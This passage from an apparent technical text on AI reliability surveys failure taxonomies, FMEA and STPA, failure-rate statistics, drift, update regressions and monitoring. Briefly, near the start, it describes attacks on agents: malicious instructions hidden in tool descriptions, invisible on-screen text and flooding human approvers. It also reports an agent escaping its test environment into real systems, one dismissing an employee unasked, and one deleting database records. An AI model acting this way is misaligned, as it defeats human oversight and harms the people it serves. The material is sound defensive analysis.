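Microsoft's classification comes from its AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces the work back to a list of machine learning failure modes that the company published in 2019. Bryan, Severi and colleagues interviewed developers, tested existing agents and carried out an FMEA for the 2025 version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. They sorted 27 failure modes by whether each is unique to agents or also occurs in other AI systems. They also classified each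 as a security failure, which compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, or a safety failure, which typically harms users or society.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories to the list after a year of testing deployed agents. They include malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description, and on-screen text that an agent can read but a person cannot. Testers exploited human approval most consistently, for example by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. A shop that relies on a manager to approve each refund should therefore treat approval as a step that can fail, and give it its own row in the FMEA.

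### MAST and the agreement between annotators

The fourth classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST; Cemri et al., 2025), covers systems in which several language-model agents work together. It is based on traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the dataset has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such systems. MAST divides failures into 14 modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. The most frequent mode, at about 16% of failures, was step repetition, in which an agent redoes finished work. Actions that did not match the agent's stated reasoning came next at 13%, followed by failure to recognise when to stop and failure to follow the task specification, each at about 12%.

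The reliability of these counts depends on whether different people would give a trace the same label. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model labelled the full dataset. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's labels agreed with those of expert annotators 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

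Such close agreement has been harder to get in later studies. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering experience practised on examples and then labelled traces using just four categories derived from MAST. Their kappa for a trace's main category was still only 0.62. In *MAESTRO* (2026), language models used as judges also sometimes disagreed about the cause of a failure, although they were given the same final answer, correct answer and definitions.

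Some of the modes are not necessarily failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents investigating technical faults and found step repetition in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent searching for a cause may have good reason to repeat a step, so step repetition is better understood as a behaviour that sometimes leads to failure. Counting it only in failed runs would make it look more harmful than it is.

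The list is also incomplete, as its creators acknowledge. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting task in which agents seeking a consensus settled on a midpoint, a behavior that no single MAST mode fits well. A newer classification in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has 26 detailed labels, drawn from 3,211 failed runs. Random samples of 50 runs contained all of its broad categories but only 81% of the detailed labels, while samples of 2,000 contained 99%. A company that reviews a few dozen failures will therefore probably learn the main types but miss some of the rare ones, which may include the most harmful.

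### One incident in four schemes

The four schemes can classify the same incident quite differently. The table applies them to two examples from Pan and colleagues. In the first, Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong advice about bereavement fares. In the second, an agent being tested on its hacking skills got out of its isolated test environment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues assigned the levels in the first row, and the other entries are based on each scheme's published definitions.

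| Scheme | Sorts failures by | Wrong fare advice | Escape from the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Level of the system | Level 1, technical component | All four levels |
| Lin and Zhang | Layer of technology | Layer 5 if the model invented the rule, layer 6 if its data were wrong | Layer 11, AI agent, with a contribution from layer 9, monitoring |
| Bryan and colleagues | Novelty, and safety or security | Existing safety failure: hallucination | Existing security failure: insufficient isolation |
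| MAST | Behaviour visible in the log | Missing or incorrect verification | Failure to follow the task specification |

Pan and colleagues classified the escape at all four levels because something went wrong at each. The agent found a route out (level 1), continued past the intended boundary (level 2) and took unauthorised actions on real systems (level 3), while the people running the test had weak oversight of it (level 4). An organisation that allows only one label per incident would have to discard three of these labels. If another organisation chose a different label for the same kind of incident, the two organisations' totals would not be comparable.

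The boundaries can be unclear even within one scheme. In one example from Bryan and colleagues, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee without consulting anyone. They classify this as "excessive agency", a security failure. In another, an agent that must add entries to a database deletes all the old ones when space runs low, which they classify as a safety failure. Neither example involves an attacker, and in both the agent goes far beyond what its users wanted.

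Much of the disagreement arises because the lists mix failure modes with causes and effects. In Microsoft's list, "incorrect permissions" is a fault, "memory poisoning" is an attack that can cause a failure, and "organizational knowledge loss" is an effect. Pan and colleagues list concept drift, a change in the relationship that a model has learned, as a failure mode, but users would notice the wrong answers it causes, not the drift itself. The refund team can still use every entry as a starting point if it puts each one in the right column of the worksheet.

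### The risk priority number

An FMEA can easily produce more failure modes than a team has time to fix. The traditional way to rank them is to give each mode three scores from 1 to 10. In the version that Rismani and colleagues used, severity rises with the harm, occurrence rises with the likelihood of the cause, and detection rises as the failure becomes harder to detect. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

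RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The refund team might score its three modes as follows:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refund is too large | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |
| The agent pays a thief for hundreds of orders | 10 | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| The customer receives two payments | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36 |

The ranking puts an error of a few dollars above a theft that could bankrupt the shop, so a team that works down the list will deal with the theft second.

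The scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. Suppose the overpayment costs $5 and the theft costs $500,000. The theft is 100,000 times as expensive, but its severity score is only 3.3 times as high. Small differences of opinion can also change the order. If one engineer persuades the others to raise the theft's detection score from 2 to 3, its RPN goes from 40 to 60 and the theft moves to the top of the ranking.

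The theft has a low detection score because the alarm will almost certainly go off. But an alarm that goes off after the money has left the account does little to reduce the loss. The team could avoid the worst mistakes if it ranked modes by severity first and used the other two scores only to separate modes of similar severity.

An occurrence score can also go out of date when the operational profile changes. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients, where cases that were rare in training may be common. The refund agent's score of 4 for overpayments might become too low if the shop started offering more complicated discounts.

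### Average severity and heavy tails

Another approach replaces the scores with a probability and an average:

Risk = P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The formula multiplies how often the agent breaks a rule by the average harm when it does. Pan and colleagues use it, and Rabanser and colleagues subtract the result from 1 to get a safety score. In their tests, a language model read the log of each task and identified any violations. The worst violation in a task counted as 0.25 if its severity was low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high.

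This fixes the problem of multiplying ranks only if the severity weights reflect the real harm. Suppose agent A commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, and agent B commits a high-severity one in 1%. Both have a risk of 0.01 and a safety score of 0.99. But if the low-severity violation is a $5 overpayment and the high-severity one is a $500,000 theft, agent B is much less safe.

Measuring severity in dollars would separate them, but average severity would often be hard to estimate. Pan and colleagues note that the severity of agent failures often has a heavy tail, meaning most failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic. The average then depends heavily on events that may not have happened yet.

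The Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every failure of the refund agent costs at least $10, and the probability that it costs more than x dollars is

P(X > x) = (10/x)^1.1, for x ≥ 10

The median loss is about $19 and the mean is $110. Half of that mean comes from losses above $10,000, which occur in about one failure in 2,000. A log of 200 failures has a 90% chance of containing no loss that large, and its expected average is then about $55, half the true mean. If the exponent were 1 or less, the mean would be infinite and no log, however long, would give a stable average.

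The shop should therefore also estimate the chance of a loss larger than it could afford. It can also reduce the tail directly. If a payment limit capped the loss from any one failure at $1,000, the mean loss would fall from $110 to about $47. Halving the number of failures instead would reduce the total expected loss by less.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They propose treating any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint. The newest models in their tests broke the rules much less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. But the customer-service test had only 26 tasks, each repeated five times under normal conditions, so it could easily have missed a severe failure that occurs once in several thousand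 tasks.

### Accidents without a broken component

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has a more basic objection to this approach. She argues that the way components interact can cause an accident even when each one does exactly what its designers specified. Making each component more reliable would not prevent such an accident, so in her view reliability and safety are different properties.

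The double payment in the refund agent's FMEA can happen even when the agent and the payment service both meet their specifications. Suppose the payment service is designed to accept requests at busy times and confirm them within two minutes, and the agent is designed to resend a request if it receives no confirmation within 30 seconds. If a confirmation takes a minute, the agent sends the request again and the customer receives two payments.

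A system can also be reliable without being safe, and the reverse. If the shop's policy is to refund customers before they return the goods, an agent that follows it perfectly will also refund fraudsters who keep the goods. An agent that refuses all refunds loses no money to fraud, but it is unreliable because it doesn't do its job.

Leveson's alternative is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that this method does not focus on failures or their likelihood, but on how the parts of a system, including people, control one another and what feedback they receive. Rismani and colleagues describe four steps, which the shop could apply as follows:

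1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The shop wants to avoid losing money. A hazard is that the agent can pay for an order that already has a refund on the way.
2. **Map the controls and feedback.** Managers set the policy, the agent sends requests to the payment service, and the service sends back confirmations.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each control, the engineers ask what happens if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. It is unsafe for the agent to send a second request while the first is still pending.
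4. **Explain how each one could happen.** The agent receives no feedback while a request is pending, so it cannot tell a slow payment from a lost one.

The analysis leads to a safety requirement that the agent must check the status of a payment before requesting it again.

Reliability engineers can reply that the double payment is a failure if they define failure for the whole system. Pan and colleagues define it this way, and the IEC's required function also includes what a system must not do. If the refund system must pay each customer exactly once, paying twice is a failure even when no component is at fault, and the shop can count that failure like any other.

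This reply answers much of the objection, but it works only if somebody thought of double payments when defining the function. Engineers who examined the agent and the payment service separately could easily miss them. The policy of refunding before a return is even harder to classify as a failure, because the agent is doing what the shop asked. To count the resulting fraud as a failure, the shop would have to judge its own policy as part of the system.

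### FMEA and STPA compared

Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on the image generator, which professional artists used in their work. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with 8 people who developed or evaluated such systems. They then applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other software, and using the finished product. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours.

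The two methods produced lists of similar length. For the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. For the stage that combined the model with two content filters, FMEA produced 14 and STPA 16. Both methods showed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words. Because such words often come from marginalised groups, the product could serve artists from those groups badly.

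STPA also found problems between teams, such as that the staff responsible for ethical and legal requirements might send their filtering rules to the product team too late to be used. FMEA missed this partly because it started from a list of six data-filtering steps, whereas the STPA diagram included both teams. An FMEA that included "send the filtering rules" as a step could have found the same delay. STPA's advantage is that analysts draw the controls and feedback, which prompts them to include people from the start.

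This comparison is weak evidence for preferring either method. The same author led all six analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced another, and none of the authors had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published reports but not against a log of the product's actual failures, which would have shown what each method missed.

STPA may need changes for learned systems. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier attempts to apply it to these systems and found that they did not extend the control diagrams to data collection and model training, or examine what happens inside the model. Qi and colleagues propose a version called DeepSTPA that covers both, and compare it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency braking system.

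STPA does not estimate likelihood, so it cannot replace failure rates. The shop could use it to work out that the agent should check a payment's status before trying again, but not to find out whether double payments happen once a year or ten times a day.

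## Failure rates: counting events against exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure in which they occurred, so calculating one requires choosing a unit of exposure. The choice of unit can affect which system looks most reliable.

Records of driverless-car tests in California show how much it can matter. The state requires companies that test cars with a human driver on board to report each disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver has to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) summarises the reports of four manufacturers from December 2017 to November 2019. The last column of the table follows from the paper's totals. A vehicle-month is one car on test for one month.

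| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Miles | Vehicle-months | Per 1,000 miles | Per vehicle-month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 1,550 | 0.083 | 0.145 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 2,079 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 179 | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 280 | 0.593 | 0.207 |

By raw count, Pony AI looks best and Waymo worst. Per mile, Waymo is best and Zoox worst. Per vehicle-month, Cruise is best and Pony AI worst. The last two rankings differ mainly because a Waymo car drove about 1,750 miles per month of testing and a Cruise car only about 615, so the Cruise car had fewer chances to fail each month.

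Miles are the better unit here, since a parked car cannot disengage. But Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco, where a mile has more junctions and pedestrians than a mile of freeway, and the records do not describe the roads. The per-mile ranking therefore reflects each company's routes as well as its software. Counting hours of driving would probably narrow the gap between Zoox and the others, because a car takes longer to drive each mile in city traffic.

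The same problem arises with agents. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 refund requests. Agent A makes 10 tool calls per request and fails 20 times, while agent B makes 40 tool calls per request and fails 30 times. Agent B has the higher failure rate per request (3% against 2%) but the lower rate per 1,000 tool calls (0.75 against 2). The shop should count requests, because customers care about whether their requests are handled. An agent could also improve its rate per tool call just by making calls it doesn't need. Tool calls are a better unit if each one carries its own risk, such as a chance of deleting a file.

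### Why incident databases cannot give rates

A list of incidents gives only the numerator of a failure rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events involving AI agents and similar systems that became public between 2022 and 2026. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot support estimates of failure rates, because it samples what people disclose and has no data on how much the agents were used. If the number of records doubled while use tripled, the rate of recorded incidents would fall by a third.

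Dividing by an outside estimate of use would not give a reliable failure rate, because nobody knows what share of failures reaches the registry. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted. Companies that publish their vulnerabilities are more visible than those that don't, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Records also differ in scope, since a whole malware campaign and a single mistake each get one record.

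Percentages within the registry can also mislead, because different groups of records come from different mixes of sources. In those 336 records, real harm occurred in 8% of the cases involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the assistant records came from researchers who had found a weakness before it harmed anyone, while more than half of the autonomous ones came from actual attacks and accidents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in the full registry the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems. The registry can still help people decide what to test, since it includes 92 failures with no attacker involved, a kind that tests based only on attacks would miss.

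### The California disengagements

The California records do have a denominator, which makes it possible to ask whether the cars improved. Pan and colleagues took the 479 disengagements from DR-AIR, a public repository of reliability data that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. They counted events by manufacturer and month and fitted a Poisson model, the standard model for counts of events that happen independently. For manufacturer m in month t,

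N_mt ~ Poisson(exp(α_m + β_m t) · x_mt)

Here N is the number of disengagements and x is the number of miles. The exponential term is the rate per mile, with α setting its level and β its trend. Multiplying by x makes mileage the exposure, so at a constant rate, a month with twice the miles should have twice the disengagements. Each month's rate is e^β times the previous month's. For Cruise, β was −0.072 and e^β was 0.930, so the rate fell by about 7% a month.

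A trend needs a margin of error, and the Poisson model supplies one by assuming that the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month, so its monthly counts should have had a standard deviation of about three around the trend. They varied more than that. Pan and colleagues measured the excess with

φ = [Σ (y − μ)² / μ] / (residual degrees of freedom)

where y is each month's count and μ is the count that the fitted model predicts. If the Poisson assumption holds, φ should be close to 1. For Waymo it was 2.03, so the variance was about twice what the model assumed.

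Statisticians call this overdispersion. A common cause is that events cluster. If roadworks on one route cause five disengagements in a week, those disengagements are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The quasi-Poisson correction allows for this by multiplying each standard error by √φ. The table gives the corrected results and the approximate 95% ranges calculated from them.

| Manufacturer | Trend β | φ | Corrected standard error | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
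|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Without the correction, Waymo's standard error was 0.011 and its trend was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline evidence of improvement. The correction reduces that distance to 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Cruise and Pony AI still show a clear improvement. Waymo may have improved too, since the corrected range runs from a 70% fall to a 27% rise between the first month and the last. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo rather than reporting progress.

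Hong and colleagues had earlier analysed the same events car by car, using curves that let the trend change over time, and reported that Waymo's rate was falling. Their fitted parameters imply that the rate rose slightly for about eight months and then fell, ending a little above 0.05 per 1,000 miles. A model with a single steady trend would partly average out the rise and the fall, so the two results are compatible. Neither is strong evidence that Waymo improved.

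Pony AI's result also deserves some caution. Hong and colleagues found that all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, which made its starting rate extremely high. The quasi-Poisson correction widens the margin of error but cannot show whether those two cars were typical.

All of these figures describe test fleets from 2017 to 2019, not today's driverless cars, and they count disengagements rather than crashes. A disengagement occurs when someone or something ends autonomous driving, so the figures include needless takeovers by nervous drivers but omit dangerous manoeuvres that the driver fails to notice. A company could halve its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which might make the tests more dangerous. Researchers use disengagements partly because responsibility for a collision is hard to determine,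 and because collisions are so rare that measuring their rate requires a very large mileage.

### Drift

The failure rate of a model with fixed weights can rise because the world becomes less like the data the model was trained on. Unlike the wear at the end of the bathtub curve, this happens whether or not anyone uses the model, and it affects every copy at once.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, distinguish three kinds of change, each with a counterpart in the formula P(failure) = Σ q(x) · P(x). Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, which is the operational profile P(x). Concept drift changes the correct answer to the same input, so q(x), the chance of failing on that input, can rise even if the model responds as before. Label shift changes the mix of correct answers, as when fraud becomes rarer. Real cases often combine these changes.

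Medicine has some of the best recent measurements. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One predicted sepsis. Its AUROC (the probability that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above one who doesn't) was 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 afterwards. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too extreme. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have noticed almost nothing in the first six months, although the risk estimates that triggered its alerts were already too extreme.

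The other three models also declined by varying amounts. Falling calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. This suggests that the hospital's record-keeping no longer matched the data the models were built to use, although evidence from four systems at one organisation cannot establish the cause.

The right repair depends on what has drifted. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a 2026 analysis of intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020, found that a model still ranked patients well in a later period but predicted too many deaths. Resetting the baseline risk would correct the overprediction, but it would not be enough for the sepsis model, which had also become worse at ranking patients.

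Retraining doesn't always stop the decline. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors over four successive periods using the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The score of a detector that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained detectors scored 6% to 10% higher but still got worse over time. The largest drop came as fraud fell from 3.49% to 3.13% of cases. Rarer fraud makes a larger share of alarms false even if the detector is equally good, but that effect could lower the F1 score by about 10% at most, so it explains only part of the decline.

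*High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but cautions that this figure does not predict how many tools in any one field will degrade. The rate of decline also depends on the kind of model. Holzinger and Colletti trained models on school portraits, product reviews and scientific abstracts from successive periods and tested them on data from later periods. The models that were most accurate in their own period generally degraded fastest, because they relied on fine details that soon changed. A company that picks the model with the best score on current data may therefore pick one that degrades quickly.

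### Retraining as repair

Reliability growth models describe the opposite trend, in which the failure rate falls because engineers fix the causes of failures. One of the models that Hong and colleagues fitted to the disengagements, the Musa–Okumoto model, gives the rate after t units of exposure as

λ(t) = θ₂ / (1 + θ₁θ₂t)

where θ₂ is the starting rate and θ₁ measures how much each repair helps. The same curve can be written as λ = θ₂ · exp(−θ₁N), where N is the expected number of failures so far. Suppose an agent starts with 0.1 failures per hour of work and θ₁ is 0.05. Each failure, once repaired, then cuts the rate by about 5%. The agent would fail about 36 times in its first 1,000 hours and 12 times in the next 1,000, by which time its rate would be 0.009 per hour.

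Pan and colleagues recommend comparing an AI system's failure record before and after each repair, including retraining. This takes more data than people might expect. If an agent failed 12 times in 6,000 tasks before retraining and 5 times in 5,000 tasks afterwards, its failure rate halved. But even if retraining had done nothing, there would be a 14% chance that five or fewer of the 17 failures came after it.

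The Musa–Okumoto curve can fall or stay flat, but it cannot rise. For Zoox, the best fit was θ₁ = 0, a constant rate, which is the closest this model can get to describing a system that is getting worse. This limitation matters for learned models because replacing a pump's seal leaves the rest of the pump unchanged, whereas retraining can change every weight, including those that produced correct answers before. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and colleagues in which an image classifier's accuracy fell and then recovered during retraining against deliberately corrupted images.

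### Updates that break what used to work

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, an older Qwen model gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and its successor chose the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version loses:

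NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

An average score can hide these losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably easier or harder for a newer model only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points, but while 17% of the problems became reliably easier, 6% became reliably harder. All nine of their comparisons, each between two models on one test, showed both gains and losses. When they randomly shuffled the results between versions, their method found almost no reliable changes, so noise cannot explain the pattern.

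They chose tests on which the models still had room to vary, so the percentages are probably higher than for ordinary work. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which compared smaller models, found no reliable change on 72% to 79% of questions. The reliable changes were large, with a median shift of 50 percentage points for one update and 90 for the other.

These findings depended on running each question repeatedly. Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have seen from a single run of each question. Across the nine comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of them were on questions that had reliably become worse. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable regressions.

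How much an update breaks depends on how people use the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether search results are relevant. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lost 28.0% of the correct judgments under one prompt and 11.5% under another. Xu and Wu found that scores on an instruction-following test fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format would fail more often.

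A company's operational profile can therefore turn an average improvement into a loss. If the success rate fell by 20 points on half of its requests and rose by 7.3 points on the rest, its overall success rate would fall by more than six points. Keeping the old model for risky requests might help, but Sheng and Lu found it hard to tell which requests those were. They tried sending the riskiest tenth back to the old model. But the old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one gets right, and only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points.

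### Detecting a change in the failure rate

An operator who watches for drift or a bad update has to decide after each new result whether to raise an alarm. A common method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which dates from 1954. It keeps a running score that rises when a result looks more like the worse failure rate than the normal one and falls otherwise, but never goes below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t)

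The operator investigates when S passes a threshold h. If the normal and worse failure rates are known, the best choice for z is the logarithm of how many times as likely the latest result is under the worse rate as under the normal rate.

Suppose a chatbot normally fails in 2% of conversations and its operator wants to know if the rate rises to 6%. A failure is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so each one adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a running score. A success is slightly less likely at 6%, so each one subtracts ln(0.98/0.94), or 0.04. Successes soon offset an isolated failure, but a run of failures raises the score.

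Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives the standard bounds for this version of CUSUM. The average number of results before a false alarm is at least e^h, and the average delay after a real change is roughly h/I, where I is the average amount each result adds to the score at the worse rate. For the chatbot, I is 0.06 × 1.10 − 0.94 × 0.04, or about 0.027.

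| Guaranteed average before a false alarm | Threshold h | Approximate delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations | 6.9 | 260 conversations |
| 10,000 conversations | 9.2 | 340 conversations |
| 100,000 conversations | 11.5 | 430 conversations |

Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore delays the alarm by fewer than 100 conversations, which is worthwhile if each failure is minor. But even at the middle threshold, about 20 customers would have had a failed conversation before the alarm, so an alarm based on the failure rate comes too late if one failure could ruin the business.

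A false-alarm rate, like a failure rate, needs a unit of exposure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) considers a detector that checks each token of a text for signs of invented content. A text of 120 tokens gives it 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per text requires a rate of about 0.01% per token. Monitoring several measurements at once also adds chances for a false alarm. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulates 12 measurements, using thresholds that had produced no false alarms on two earlier healthy records. On new healthy data, at least one of the 12 gave a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

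Operators can also set a stricter target than an average. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists two options, limiting the probability of a false alarm either within a fixed period or over all time. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling this probability often delays detection. The simple bounds above assume that results are independent, which is doubtful for successive turns of one conversation. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking instead for a change in how each result depends on earlier ones.

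The operator also has to find out which results were failures, which can take longer than the statistics require. In Kopanitsa's study, it took 3 to 14 days to confirm sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm the diagnoses that another model supported. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately, and their frequency tended to change before or alongside the models' performance. Monitoring them would give an earlier warning but would also raise some alarms about harmless changes.

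### Evidence from one version to the next

An update also makes earlier failure data a less reliable guide to the system's current failure rate. If a chatbot's first version failed in 2% of 100,000 conversations, the operator knows that version's rate precisely. The second version may have a different rate, and its first 500 conversations would contain only about ten failures if nothing had changed, too few to estimate its rate precisely. Pooling the two records would give a figure close to 2% almost regardless of how the new version performs. A CUSUM monitor that still uses the old rate as its baseline may also raise repeated alarms about a change the operator made on purpose.

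Frequent updates can make it impossible to estimate any version's rate precisely. If Waymo had released new software every month, each version would have had about nine disengagements, and a count of nine is compatible with a true average from about 4 to 17. Pan and colleagues' trend model has no term for the software version, so it represents any sudden change in the rate between versions as a smooth monthly change.

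The definition of failure, the operational profile and the test cases can all carry over to the new version. Rerunning the same cases on both versions shows more than comparing separate records. The best time to do this is before the switch, while both versions are available. Xu and Wu point out that vendors retire old models on published schedules, so a company that rents its model may not be able to go back to the old version.

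## How much failure-free testing shows a low failure rate

If a new version of a system passes every test, that limits how high its failure rate could plausibly be, and passing more tests lowers the limit. This doesn't prove that the system never fails, since a system that fails once in a million demands will almost always pass a thousand tests.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands. Its chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

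(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 demands without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or about one failure in 3,300 demands. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Modest targets need few tests. Zhao's hypothetical billing chatbot had to keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations, so about 120 conversations without a serious failure would be enough.

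A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. An operator who wanted to show a rate below 3 in 10,000 would then need about 15,800 demands in total instead of 10,000.

The demands must also be independent. If an operator sends each of 100 prompts 100 times, and the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the 10,000 responses count as only 100 tests.

### Targets beyond the reach of testing

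If exposure is measured in hours and the failure rate is a constant λ, the probability of no failures in t hours is exp(−λt), and the same reasoning gives a required test time of t = 3/λ. Civil aviation's best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

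The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many such systems. They also note that the official requirement excludes software faults.

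In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a stricter case, in which the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission is one in a billion. With ten copies of the system on test, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies, it would still be 114 years.

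Repairing faults along the way doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the probability of failure on each input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If the program kept improving at that pace, it would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures usually turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In a command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated MTTF at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. A repair can also add a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

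Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which combine an assessor's prior belief with the test results. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has this chance of running for another t hours:

P(no failure for t more hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. A much higher estimate is justified only if there were good reasons to trust the system before the test began.

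Such reasons are hard to find. If a development method has met its target on all n previous projects, and the assessor knows nothing else, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. This assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure the resemblance. A mathematical proof could also provide a reason, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Such a description is hard to write for learned models. The National Academies note that nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car, and that existing proof methods don't scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

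Some systems are very reliable, though. US telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. The evidence of this reliability came from many switches in service over many years, so nobody had it when the first ones were installed.

### Driverless cars and the 275 million miles

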